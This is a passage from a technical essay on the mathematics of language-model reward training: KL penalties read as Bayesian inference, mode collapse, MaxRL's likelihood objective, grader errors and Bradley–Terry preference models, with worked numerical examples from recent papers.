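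The post describes a way to hold the entropy constant. In its example, an agent chooses whether a coin or a die settles some question. The analyst can suppose that both are always thrown and include both results in the description of the world. The choice then affects only which result counts, and only the KL divergence is left to minimize. The best action is the same under either description.

An agent will match the target if its objective also rewards entropy, because maximizing $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[u]+H(p_a)$ is the same as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(p_a\,\|\,q)$. An older framework called *control as inference* has this form. It defines an event, "optimality", whose probability is $e^{r}$ when the reward is $r$ (with all rewards at or below zero), and is used to infer what the agent probably did, given that the event happened. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference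 also represents preferences as a probability distribution, but adds a term for gaining information. In his post, Wentworth suspected that Friston had "already said all this", and a reader who compared the formulas agreed.

### Is the identity empty?

Because the identity fits every utility function, it rules out no behaviour. It also does not determine $\alpha$. Doubling $\alpha$ changes the builder's target probabilities to 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21 without changing any decision, so we cannot tell from the builder's choices whether the target probability of a finished house is 57% or 76%. That probability is also not a belief, since the builder may be quite sure that the house will never be finished.

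A reader called localdeity objected in the comments that the identity holds only in a "degenerate sense". Suppose the world has $2^{100}$ possible states and somebody likes three quarters of them. Giving them everything they want shortens the description of the world from 100 bits to 99.58, however much they care. johnswentworth replied that this is a feature, because such a person is easy to satisfy and the small reduction reflects that. localdeity then imagined a wall of 100 pigeonholes and ten heavy rocks. Filling the top row takes more work than filling the bottom one, but both arrangements are equally specific. johnswentworth answered that lifting rocks uses energy that could have shortened the description of some other part of the world.

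These replies show that counting bits can be informative once someone has chosen a description of the world and a value of $\alpha$. The identity does not supply either of these, but as a translation it lets people apply information theory to problems about goals.

The value of $\alpha$ matters only when the objective includes an entropy term. An agent with a small $\alpha$ then acts almost at random, while one with a large $\alpha$ almost always picks the best outcome. Reward training for language models often includes a term of this kind.

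### Reward with a KL penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty when the policy $\pi$ departs from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the best policy looks like. Define

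$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. Then $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=\log\pi^*(y)-r(y)/\beta+\log Z$. Putting this into the penalty cancels the expected reward and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Direct preference optimization, the method used to train Olmo 3 on comparisons, relies on this formula.

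The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The reference model takes the place of the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the probability of the evidence. Suppose a reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

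| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 2.02 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

The reference model gives A six times as often as C. With $\beta=1$, C's two-point advantage multiplies its odds against A by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which makes C slightly more common than A. With $\beta=0.25$, the same advantage multiplies them by $e^8$, or nearly 3,000.

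Without the penalty, the policy collapses onto C. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to C adds 0.02 to the average reward whether C already has 10% or 99%, so the average keeps rising until C has all the probability. Korbak and colleagues stress that the collapse would happen even with a perfectly accurate reward and a perfect search for good answers.

Whether the collapse is harmful depends on what people want. Someone who needs one translation may be happy with the best one every time. Korbak and colleagues accept this, but point out that a spread of answers also shows how uncertain the model is, and that combining several answers often works better than taking the single most probable one. Someone who wants ten different ideas could also reward variety directly, which would not depend on how often the reference model produced each one.

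If the reward equals utility, the penalty lowers the utility the policy achieves. With $\beta=1$, the policy achieves 1.06 out of a possible 2, a regret of 0.94. This calculation does not show whether the penalty protects people when the reward is wrong.

### Evidence that nobody observed

In an ordinary use of Bayes' rule, the evidence is something that happened. A reward can sometimes be read as evidence of this kind. Suppose the reference model writes answers A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a rater would accept them with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. If the reward is the logarithm of the acceptance probability and $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the three answers 33%, 42% and 25% of the time. These are the probabilities that the reference model wrote each answer, given that the rater accepted the answer. If a developer instead uses the acceptance probability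 itself as the reward, the best policy gives the answers 50%, 34% and 17% of the time, which no longer matches those probabilities.

For other rewards, a developer can invent a suitable event. The developer draws an answer from the reference model, keeps it with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and otherwise discards it and draws again. In the example with $\beta=1$, this keeps 14% of the A answers, 37% of the B answers and all the C answers. The kept answers are A, B and C in the proportions 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, as the formula requires. So the best policy is a conditional distribution, but it is conditional on a coin toss whose odds the developer chose, which gives no new information about the answers.

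Reward differs from real evidence because using the same reward again changes the probabilities again. If a developer takes the policy from the $\beta=1$ row as a new reference model and trains it again with the same reward and $\beta$, the probabilities move to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, the same as after a single round with $\beta=0.5$. Conditioning on the same observation a second time should leave the probabilities unchanged.

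$\beta$ is therefore an exchange rate between reward and log-probability. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the $\beta$ needed to reach a given accuracy depends on the reference model. Suppose a developer rewards correct answers with 1 and all others with 0, and wants a policy that is right 90% of the time. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, $\beta$ must be 0.23. If it is right half the time, $\beta$ must be 0.45, and if it is right 90% of the time, $\beta$ must be infinite. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the target accuracy and calculate $\beta$ from it.

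The formula does account for some of what happens in training. In 2022, according to Korbak and colleagues, Bai and colleagues found that average reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Korbak and colleagues list this as something their account does not yet explain. For small departures, though, it follows from the formula. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward across the reference model's answers, the gain in reward is about $\sigma^2/\beta$ and the divergence about $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so

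$$\text{gain}\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

In the example with $\beta=1$, this predicts a gain of 0.52, and the actual gain is 0.56. It explains at most part of the pattern that Bai and colleagues found, because that pattern lasted throughout training.

### Rewards for correct answers

The Bayesian reading works best when a program can check each answer and the reward is 1 or 0. Reward alone then doesn't determine a single best policy, because a model that always writes the same correct proof earns as much as one that writes a thousand different correct proofs.

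The KL penalty determines how the policy divides probability among the correct answers. Every correct answer has the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and preserves their proportions. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of a wrong answer also approaches zero, and the policy approaches the *filtered model*, which is the reference model conditional on being correct. Here the evidence is a real event that the checker detects, and conditioning on it a second time changes nothing. Dymetman notes that, of all policies that are always correct, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence to the reference model.

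If this reading is right, rare solutions should stay rare compared with common ones. If the reference model is right 1% of the time, no correct answer can become more than 100 times as probable as before. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same limit, noting that the update multiplies the reference model's probabilities and so confines exploration to what that model already writes. This kind of training can still produce what most people would call a new ability, although some researchers infer that it cannot. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts would solve it every time after perfect filtering. The practical difficulty is that a policy learning from its own answers must first produce a correct one by chance.

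The formula also implies that the optimal policy is more likely than the reference model to solve, in a single attempt, any problem that the reference model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. It would therefore be more likely to solve such a problem at least once in 256 attempts. If a trained policy solves fewer problems than the reference model within 256 attempts, training has not reached the optimum.

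### When a policy cannot match its target

Training with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which penalizes a policy only lightly for leaving out outputs that are common under the target $\pi^*$. The forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, penalizes such omissions heavily. If the policy can match the target exactly, both divergences have the same optimum. The direction matters when the policy cannot match the target or when training stops early.

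Suppose a model solves a problem by one of two methods, chosen with equal probability. It succeeds 90% of the time with the first method and 60% with the second. The first method produces 60% of its correct answers, so the filtered model would use that method 60% of the time and never fail. But suppose training can change only how often the model uses each method, not how well it carries them out. Reward training with $\beta=0.05$ then leads it to use the first method 99.8% of the time, with an accuracy of 90%. Minimizing the forward KL divergence from the filtered model reproduces the filtered model's 60–40 split, with an accuracy of 78%. Somebody with one attempt at this problem should prefer the result of reward training, but somebody who will later meet problems that only the second method can solve may prefer the 60–40 split.

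Dymetman calculated a similar case exactly. A small model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence counts as correct if the last digit equals the first. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the reference model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The policy chooses the last digit based only on the middle one, so its choice can't depend directly on the first. With $\beta=0.2$, reward training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the policy can produce by copying the previous digit. With $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone. Minimizing forward KL kept much more of the variety, but the resulting policy was correct only 39% of the time.

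Training can collapse even when the policy is not limited. Step-by-step training that started from the reference model collapsed at small $\beta$ even though the model could see both earlier digits and so could match the filtered model exactly.

### What happened in training

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested these ideas on mathematical proofs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 10,000 problems. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepted it, and 0 otherwise. They compared their own method, which trains directly toward the filtered model, with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same question.

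The method has a setting that runs from 0, for forward KL, to 1, for reverse KL. Near 0, training reinforces a correct proof much more strongly if the model writes it less often than the filtered model would. Near 1, training reinforces all correct proofs almost equally, and the method becomes ordinary reward maximization. The table gives results on 200 problems not used in training.

| Training | Success per attempt | Problems solved within 256 attempts |
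|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| Filtered target, setting 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| Filtered target, setting 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| Filtered target, setting 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| Filtered target, setting 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

The model trained with GRPO and no penalty did much better than the reference model on a single attempt. The reference model was ahead by 16 attempts, and with 256 it solved 11 more problems. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times. The theory predicts this collapse when training uses reward alone, and it correctly predicted that the penalty would prevent it.

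The size of the improvement fits the theory less well. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct proof by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, the policy should solve it on more than 99%. Since the reference model solved 86.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, the policy's success rate per attempt should have approached that figure, but it reached only 60.7%. An exact match was unlikely because the test problems were new to the policy and training lasted only 200 steps, but the trained policy was clearly far from the one in the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also suggests that the Bayesian result is unlikely to hold exactly when developers limit the divergence by stopping training early instead of using an explicit penalty.

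Kruszewski and colleagues blame the loss of variety on the direction of the divergence. Results from their own method support this. Raising the setting from 0.25 to 0.999 leaves the target unchanged but reduces the number of problems solved within 256 attempts from 177 to 163. The method's advantage over GRPO with a penalty is much smaller, at three problems out of 200. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the direction matters because the network cannot represent the filtered model or because the direction changes the path training takes.

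Likelihood training can also target the filtered model. If a developer draws answers from the reference model, keeps the correct ones and trains a policy to give them high likelihood, the training minimizes the forward KL divergence from the filtered model to the policy. Reward training with a very small $\beta$ has nearly the same target but minimizes the reverse KL divergence, so the two methods can produce different policies.

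### Attempts to keep more answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame reverse KL. But in their derivation the weight on entropy goes to zero, so the target puts all its probability on the single best answer. Matching that target by forward KL would collapse the policy too. Their remedy takes a group of the policy's own answers, gives each a target probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$ within the group, where $\alpha$ is a fixed positive number, and penalizes squared differences from those targets. On optimization problems such as planning routes, it scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO. On versions with images, it scored 43.1%, against 38.4%. These results don't show that forward KL caused the gains, because the method changes both the target and the measure of distance. The method also cannot give a target probability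 to an answer that the policy never writes.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to expected reward and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. Outcomes the policy rarely produces then receive more reward, and the policy's probabilities become proportional to the original rewards. For rewards of 0, 1 and 2, these probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. No rule of probability favours this target over $\pi^*$, so developers have to decide which kind of variety is worth keeping.

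Variety in wording can hide a loss of variety in ideas. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) counted the distinct approaches that models took to mathematics problems. After reward training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model covered fewer approaches than before under every method tested, including those designed to preserve diversity. None of the diversity-preserving methods clearly outperformed GRPO, and the number of approaches kept falling as training continued.

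The most serious losses come late in training. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found that accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly in two model families and under five training recipes, one with a KL penalty. They argue that training concentrates the model on one strategy per problem until it can no longer solve varied problems. They also prove that a KL penalty cannot always prevent this, because the optimum itself puts nearly all its probability on one strategy when that strategy's reward advantage is large compared with $\beta$. In the example with three answers, C already has 95% of the probability at $\beta=0.25$.

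The drop in accuracy is harder to explain as a property of the optimum. A policy that is less accurate than the reference model on the training problems receives less reward and is also penalized, so the reference model would score higher on the objective that training is supposed to maximize. Training that ends with such a policy has failed as optimization. Huang, Xu and Li had more success with training that provides several methods for each problem and stops any one from dominating, which raised scores by up to 13.4 percentage points over strong alternatives.

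More variety is not always an improvement. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL as penalties for diverging from the reference model, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reverse KL worked better on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's answers more random than was useful.

### Forgetting old skills

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that reinforcement learning is safer than training on demonstrations when a model has to learn a new skill without losing an old one. Training on demonstrations minimizes forward KL and, according to the textbook, pulls probability away from old behaviour, even though forward KL penalizes omissions. The textbook says reinforcement learning can adjust new behaviour and leave the old alone, and attributes this difference to the mode-seeking character of reverse KL.

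Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a simple case that suggests a different explanation. Suppose a model gives a share $b$ of its probability to old behaviour and the rest to new, and the two never overlap. If the training data contain only new behaviour, and the model already imitates that behaviour perfectly, its forward KL loss is

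$$\ln\frac{1}{1-b}.$$

With half the probability on old behaviour, the loss is 0.69. It falls to zero only when the old behaviour has zero probability, even if the model could still produce it perfectly. Reverse KL avoids this in their analysis, but the target in that case includes the old behaviour.

The two cases therefore differ in their targets as well as in the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL would also keep the old behaviour if its target contained the same mix of old and new. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if 20% of the training examples come from the old behaviour, the best model under forward KL gives it 20% of the probability. In reward training, the reference model automatically puts old behaviour into the target, but the reward can still remove it. If old and new behaviour start with equal probability and the new behaviour earns one more point of reward,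 the best policy with $\beta=0.1$ keeps the old behaviour less than 0.01% of the time.

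## Maximizing average success or the likelihood of success

When a program marks each answer right or wrong, ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This maximizes the average, over the training problems, of the probability $p$ that the model solves a problem in one attempt. Maximum likelihood would instead maximize the average of $\log p$. Neither objective discourages guessing, since both treat "I don't know" as a failure. Both are highest when the model solves every problem every time, so the choice between them matters only when the model sometimes fails.

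Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. Raising either rate by one percentage point increases average success by the same amount. But raising the first from 90% to 91% adds only $\ln(0.91/0.90)=0.011$ to the log-likelihood, while raising the second from 1% to 2% adds $\ln 2=0.693$, or 63 times as much.

### Likelihood as a sum over repeated attempts

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, show that average success is the first term of a series for the log-likelihood. Write $f=1-p$ for the probability of failure. The derivation starts from the geometric series

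$$\frac{1}{1-f}=1+f+f^2+f^3+\dots$$

Integrating both sides from zero to $f$ gives $-\ln(1-f)=f+f^2/2+f^3/3+\dots$, and therefore

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The first term is $-(1-p)$, or $p-1$, which increases with $p$. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes only this term, which approximates the full sum well for easy problems but poorly for hard ones. At $p=0.9$, the first term is −0.10 and the full sum is −0.105, but at $p=0.01$ they are −0.99 and −4.61.

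Since $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail, the later terms reward a model for solving a problem at least once in two attempts, in three, and so on. Keeping the first $T$ terms gives an objective between average success and likelihood. A small increase in $p$ is then worth

$$1+(1-p)+\dots+(1-p)^{T-1}=\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}$$

times as much as it is under average success. This factor is 1 when $T=1$ and approaches $1/p$ as $T$ grows.

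### Dividing by the number of successes

Nobody can calculate $p$ directly for a language model, so training has to estimate it from attempts. Tajwar and colleagues' algorithm, *MaxRL*, has the model attempt each problem $N$ times. Let $r_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ is correct and 0 if not, let $K$ be the number of correct attempts, and let $S_i$ be the change to the model's settings that most increases the log-probability of attempt $i$. The basic reinforcement learning method, REINFORCE, and MaxRL update the model by

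$$g_{\text{REINFORCE}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r_iS_i,\qquad g_{\text{MaxRL}}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^N r_iS_i.$$

If no attempt succeeds, the REINFORCE and MaxRL updates are both zero. Suppose a model attempts two problems 16 times each, solving the first eight times and the second once. REINFORCE gives every correct answer a weight of 1/16, so the first problem has eight times the influence of the second. MaxRL gives each of the eight correct answers to the first problem a weight of 1/8 and the single correct answer to the second a weight of 1, so the two problems have equal influence.

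The slope of $\log p$ is the slope of $p$ divided by $p$, which equals the average of $S_i$ over correct attempts. MaxRL's update is therefore right on average for likelihood whenever at least one attempt succeeds, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. Averaged over all cases, the update is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p,$$

which is exactly the slope of the first $N$ terms of the series. With REINFORCE, more attempts reduce the noise in the update but leave the objective the same. With MaxRL, they also move the objective closer to likelihood.

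According to Song and colleagues, both methods train the model to imitate its own correct answers, but REINFORCE in effect samples each problem in proportion to the model's success rate on it, while full likelihood samples all problems equally often.

In practice, to reduce noise, MaxRL also subtracts the average of $S_i$ over all attempts. It skips problems where no attempt is correct. These two steps together remove one term from the series, leaving $N-1$ terms. The table shows what a small increase in $p$ is worth under each objective. GRPO, the common method compared earlier, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

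| Success probability | Average success | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 attempts | MaxRL, 128 attempts | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 72.1 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 7.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives the same extra weight to problems the model almost always solves as to those it almost never solves. These weights don't account for how easily training can change the probability of success $p$, which is hardest to change near 0 and 1. When this is included, according to *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), REINFORCE and GRPO both concentrate on problems of middling difficulty. A weight of $1/p$ shifts the effort to problems the model usually fails.

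### Sharing effort between problems

The two objectives can favor different policies when doing better on some problems means doing worse on others. Suppose 70% of problems can be solved only by method A and the other 30% only by method B. Each method always works on its own kind of problem, but the model cannot tell the two kinds apart, so it can learn only how often to use each method.

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) places average success and likelihood on one scale. It weights a small increase in $p$ by $p^{-\gamma}$, so $\gamma=0$ gives average success and $\gamma=1$ gives likelihood. The table shows the best policy for several values of $\gamma$.

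| $\gamma$ | Use of method A | Problems solved in one attempt | Problems solved within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average success) | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 94% |
| 1 (likelihood) | 70% | 58% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 60% | 54% | 99.8% |
| Infinite (worst problem only) | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |

Economists use the same scale to combine the utilities of different people, who correspond to the different problems in training. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) describes 0 as the utilitarian sum, 1 as Nash welfare, and the infinite end as the Rawlsian rule of helping whoever is worst off. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) traces Nash welfare to John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining.

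The best row depends on how the model will be used. The first row is best for a person who will read one answer, while a mathematician who can check ten proofs automatically would give up some success on the first attempt for a better chance that one of the ten is correct. None of the rows accounts for how much people need each problem solved. Likelihood gives a hard problem extra weight because the model fails at it, even if the problem is a pointless puzzle. A developer who knows which problems matter would have to add weights for importance separately.

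Zheng also argues that likelihood is not always the best objective, even for a fixed measure of success. The best $\gamma$ depends on how readily training improves performance on each problem and on how noisy the updates are. Updates are noisier when $\gamma$ is above 1 because a few lucky successes then have a large effect. Zheng supports this argument with theory and stylized examples but does not train a language model.

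In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Yinuo Liu (2026) proves that some of these trade-offs are unavoidable. If each method solves some problems that no other method solves, any change that raises average success must lower success on at least one problem. But if one method is at least as good as all the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without lowering success on any of them. The theorem does not address how closely real models fit either case, which is an empirical question.

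### The reported gains

Tajwar and colleagues compared MaxRL with other methods on mazes and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The maze model had 3 million parameters and the GSM8K model 360 million, and both made 128 attempts at each training problem. One of the other methods, PKPO, directly maximizes the chance of at least one success, here within 16 attempts.

| Method | Mazes, 1 attempt | Mazes, 256 attempts | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 1,024 attempts |
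|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| PKPO | 74.5% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% | 33.2% | 83.4% |

MaxRL also had a higher success rate than PKPO with 16 attempts, which is what PKPO was maximizing: 92.2% to 76.7% on mazes and 60.3% to 53.6% on GSM8K. On GSM8K, GRPO reached its best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30.

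The largest experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 attempts per problem. On four tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on a single attempt, and it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to reach the same chance of at least one correct answer. On four further tests, it needed up to 20.5 times fewer. The reported gain of "up to 20×" comes from these results.

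The gain depends on having a perfect checker to pick out the correct answer. That is realistic for formal proofs, but not for most questions people ask a chatbot. Without a checker, Tajwar and colleagues took the most common of several thousand answers from the 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 74.0% with MaxRL and 72.4% with GRPO on one test, and 26.7% against 23.3% on AIME 2025, a difference of one problem out of 30. The comparison also used GRPO without a KL penalty. In Kruszewski and colleagues' experiments on formal proofs, that penalty had prevented GRPO from losing variety, so part of the 20-fold gain may reflect how much variety GRPO lost.

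With 4,096 attempts at each AIME problem, the MaxRL model solved 27 of the 30 at least once, while the original model and the GRPO model each solved 23. The MaxRL model solved three problems that neither of the others did, but in only 15 of 12,288 attempts at them. This is weak evidence of a new ability, since the other models may also solve them very occasionally.

MaxRL may not help everywhere. In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) used MaxRL's weighting to train a model that writes and solves its own programming problems. Early runs showed no large or consistent difference from GRPO's weighting, but they were not a controlled comparison.

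### The case for likelihood

Tajwar and colleagues call likelihood "the principled objective" for the same reasons it is standard when a model learns from labelled examples. One reason is that the log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which matters when the right answer is uncertain and the model should learn how probable each answer is.

But a mathematics problem has a fixed answer, and $p$ is how often the model finds it. Since $p$ is not a forecast, it has no true probability to match, so properness gives no reason to prefer likelihood to average success.

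Maximizing likelihood maximizes the probability of solving every problem with one attempt at each, because the sum of the logarithms of the success rates is the logarithm of their product. In the example with success rates of 90% and 1%, that probability is 0.9%. Raising the first rate to 91% barely changes it, but raising the second to 2% doubles it. Somebody who needs every answer to be right should therefore maximize likelihood, while somebody who gains the same amount from each right answer should maximize average success.

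The experiments support a more practical argument for MaxRL, because it often achieved higher average success than methods that maximize average success directly. The clearest case is a network that learned to classify photographs into 1,000 categories by guessing. Its initial success rate was about 0.1%, and REINFORCE barely improved it because successes were so rare. MaxRL came close to matching ordinary cross-entropy training once it had about 1,000 guesses per photograph. Likelihood here works like the surrogate losses in decision-focused learning, which make an already chosen goal easier to reach. Developers can test for this benefit on each task, and they don't have to care more about hard problems to want it.

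### When the grader makes mistakes

Random mistakes by the grader weaken MaxRL's emphasis on hard problems. Suppose the grader accepts a random 5% of wrong answers on every problem, so the measured success rate is $0.05+0.95p$, where $p$ is the true success rate. The measured average is highest when the true average is highest, so ordinary reinforcement learning still has the right goal. But under the likelihood objective, a small increase in $p$ from 1% now gets a weight of 16 instead of 100, because the false successes make hard problems look easier.

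Test errors are more dangerous when they repeat. Weak tests may accept one particular wrong program every time, which *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes as "a standing reward for a specific wrong program". Suppose that on a hard problem, a model writes such a program 5% of the time and a correct one 1% of the time. On an easy problem, it is right 90% of the time and the tests make no mistakes. The wrong program would receive 5% of the total weight on accepted answers across both problems under REINFORCE, 32% under MaxRL with 16 attempts, and 42% under full likelihood.

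Graders often accept wrong answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that public tests for programming problems caught 82–91% of wrong answers. A language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13% of its wrong ones, although it rejected few correct ones. The paper therefore recommends trusting rejections and treating accepted answers as unconfirmed, whereas MaxRL relies mainly on accepted answers.

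Experiments with GRPO suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on six tests after training with a clean grader. Wrongly rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered the average to 47.8%, and wrongly accepting 10% of incorrect ones lowered it to 46.8%.

A grader's error rate alone does not predict how much its errors harm training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with a grader that accepted numbers close to the right answer. Halving the accepted range to include only numbers above the right answer, or only numbers below it, made the results worse, probably because it pushed the model consistently in one direction. These experiments did not test MaxRL, but the calculation above suggests that it needs a more reliable grader than REINFORCE does, especially on hard problems.

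### Partial credit

MaxRL needs answers to be simply right or wrong. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1 by treating every threshold $\tau$ as a separate pass mark. The average reward equals the probability of beating the threshold, averaged over all thresholds. Their method, TailRL, averages the logarithm of that probability instead:

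$$J_{\text{average}}=\int_0^1\Pr(r>\tau)\,d\tau,\qquad J_{\text{TailRL}}=\int_0^1\log\Pr(r>\tau)\,d\tau.$$

In its full form, this objective can rank policies strangely. A policy that always earns a reward of 0.9 never beats a threshold of 0.95, so it scores minus infinity. A policy that earns a reward of 1 on 1% of attempts and 0 on the rest scores higher, at −4.6. As in MaxRL, limiting the number of attempts truncates the series. With 16 terms, the ranking reverses, and the steady policy scores −0.34 while the erratic one scores −3.23.

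TailRL did well where high rewards were rare but valuable. On a task of making programs run faster, GRPO and another standard method ended up copying the original program, while the best of 1,024 attempts by the TailRL model achieved a 7.7-fold speedup. In a maze task with a starting success rate of 0.01%, TailRL learned, but methods based on average reward failed.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues give every threshold equal weight and prove that any other positive weighting is equivalent to rescaling the rewards. A developer therefore still has to decide how much to value an improvement from 0.8 to 0.9 compared with one from 0.1 to 0.2.

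## Inferring values from people's choices

No program can check most of the answers people want from a chatbot, so developers have to learn from people which answers are good. People find it hard to score an answer but can usually say which of two they prefer. Developers therefore collect comparisons and look for the rewards that make those comparisons most likely.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual formula takes its name from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each answer $y$ to a prompt has a reward $r(y)$, and the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

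$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}=\sigma(r(a)-r(b)),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. If a person chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l)),$$

which is the cross-entropy loss for a yes-or-no event. If people really do choose this way, maximum likelihood recovers the true rewards, apart from the arbitrary constant, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes.

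Reading these rewards as utilities requires further assumptions, including that everybody shares a single scale. If 73 out of 100 people choose A over B, the model fits a reward gap of about 1. Perhaps all 100 slightly prefer A and 27 chose B by mistake, or perhaps 73 love A and 27 hate it. The model has one reward per answer and no information about who made each choice, so it fits the same gap in both cases.

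The noise in people's choices must also have the assumed form, because the model infers how much more they value one option than another entirely from how often they choose the less valued one. Someone who never wavered would reveal only the order of their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points to framing effects, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities, which push real choices in a consistent direction rather than randomly around a true preference. A model could try to learn people's biases along with their preferences, but the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues some goals and a person who has the opposite goals and works against them. The paper suggests modelling mistakes as the result of limited time and thought, which would give more weight to choices that people made after longer deliberation.

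Finally, the choices have to reflect what is good for the chooser. But developers usually ask annotators which answer is more helpful or less harmful, and an annotator can judge that without benefiting from either answer.

### Direct preference optimization

Fitting a reward model to comparisons and then training the policy on it with a KL penalty is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does both in one step. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ gives the reward:

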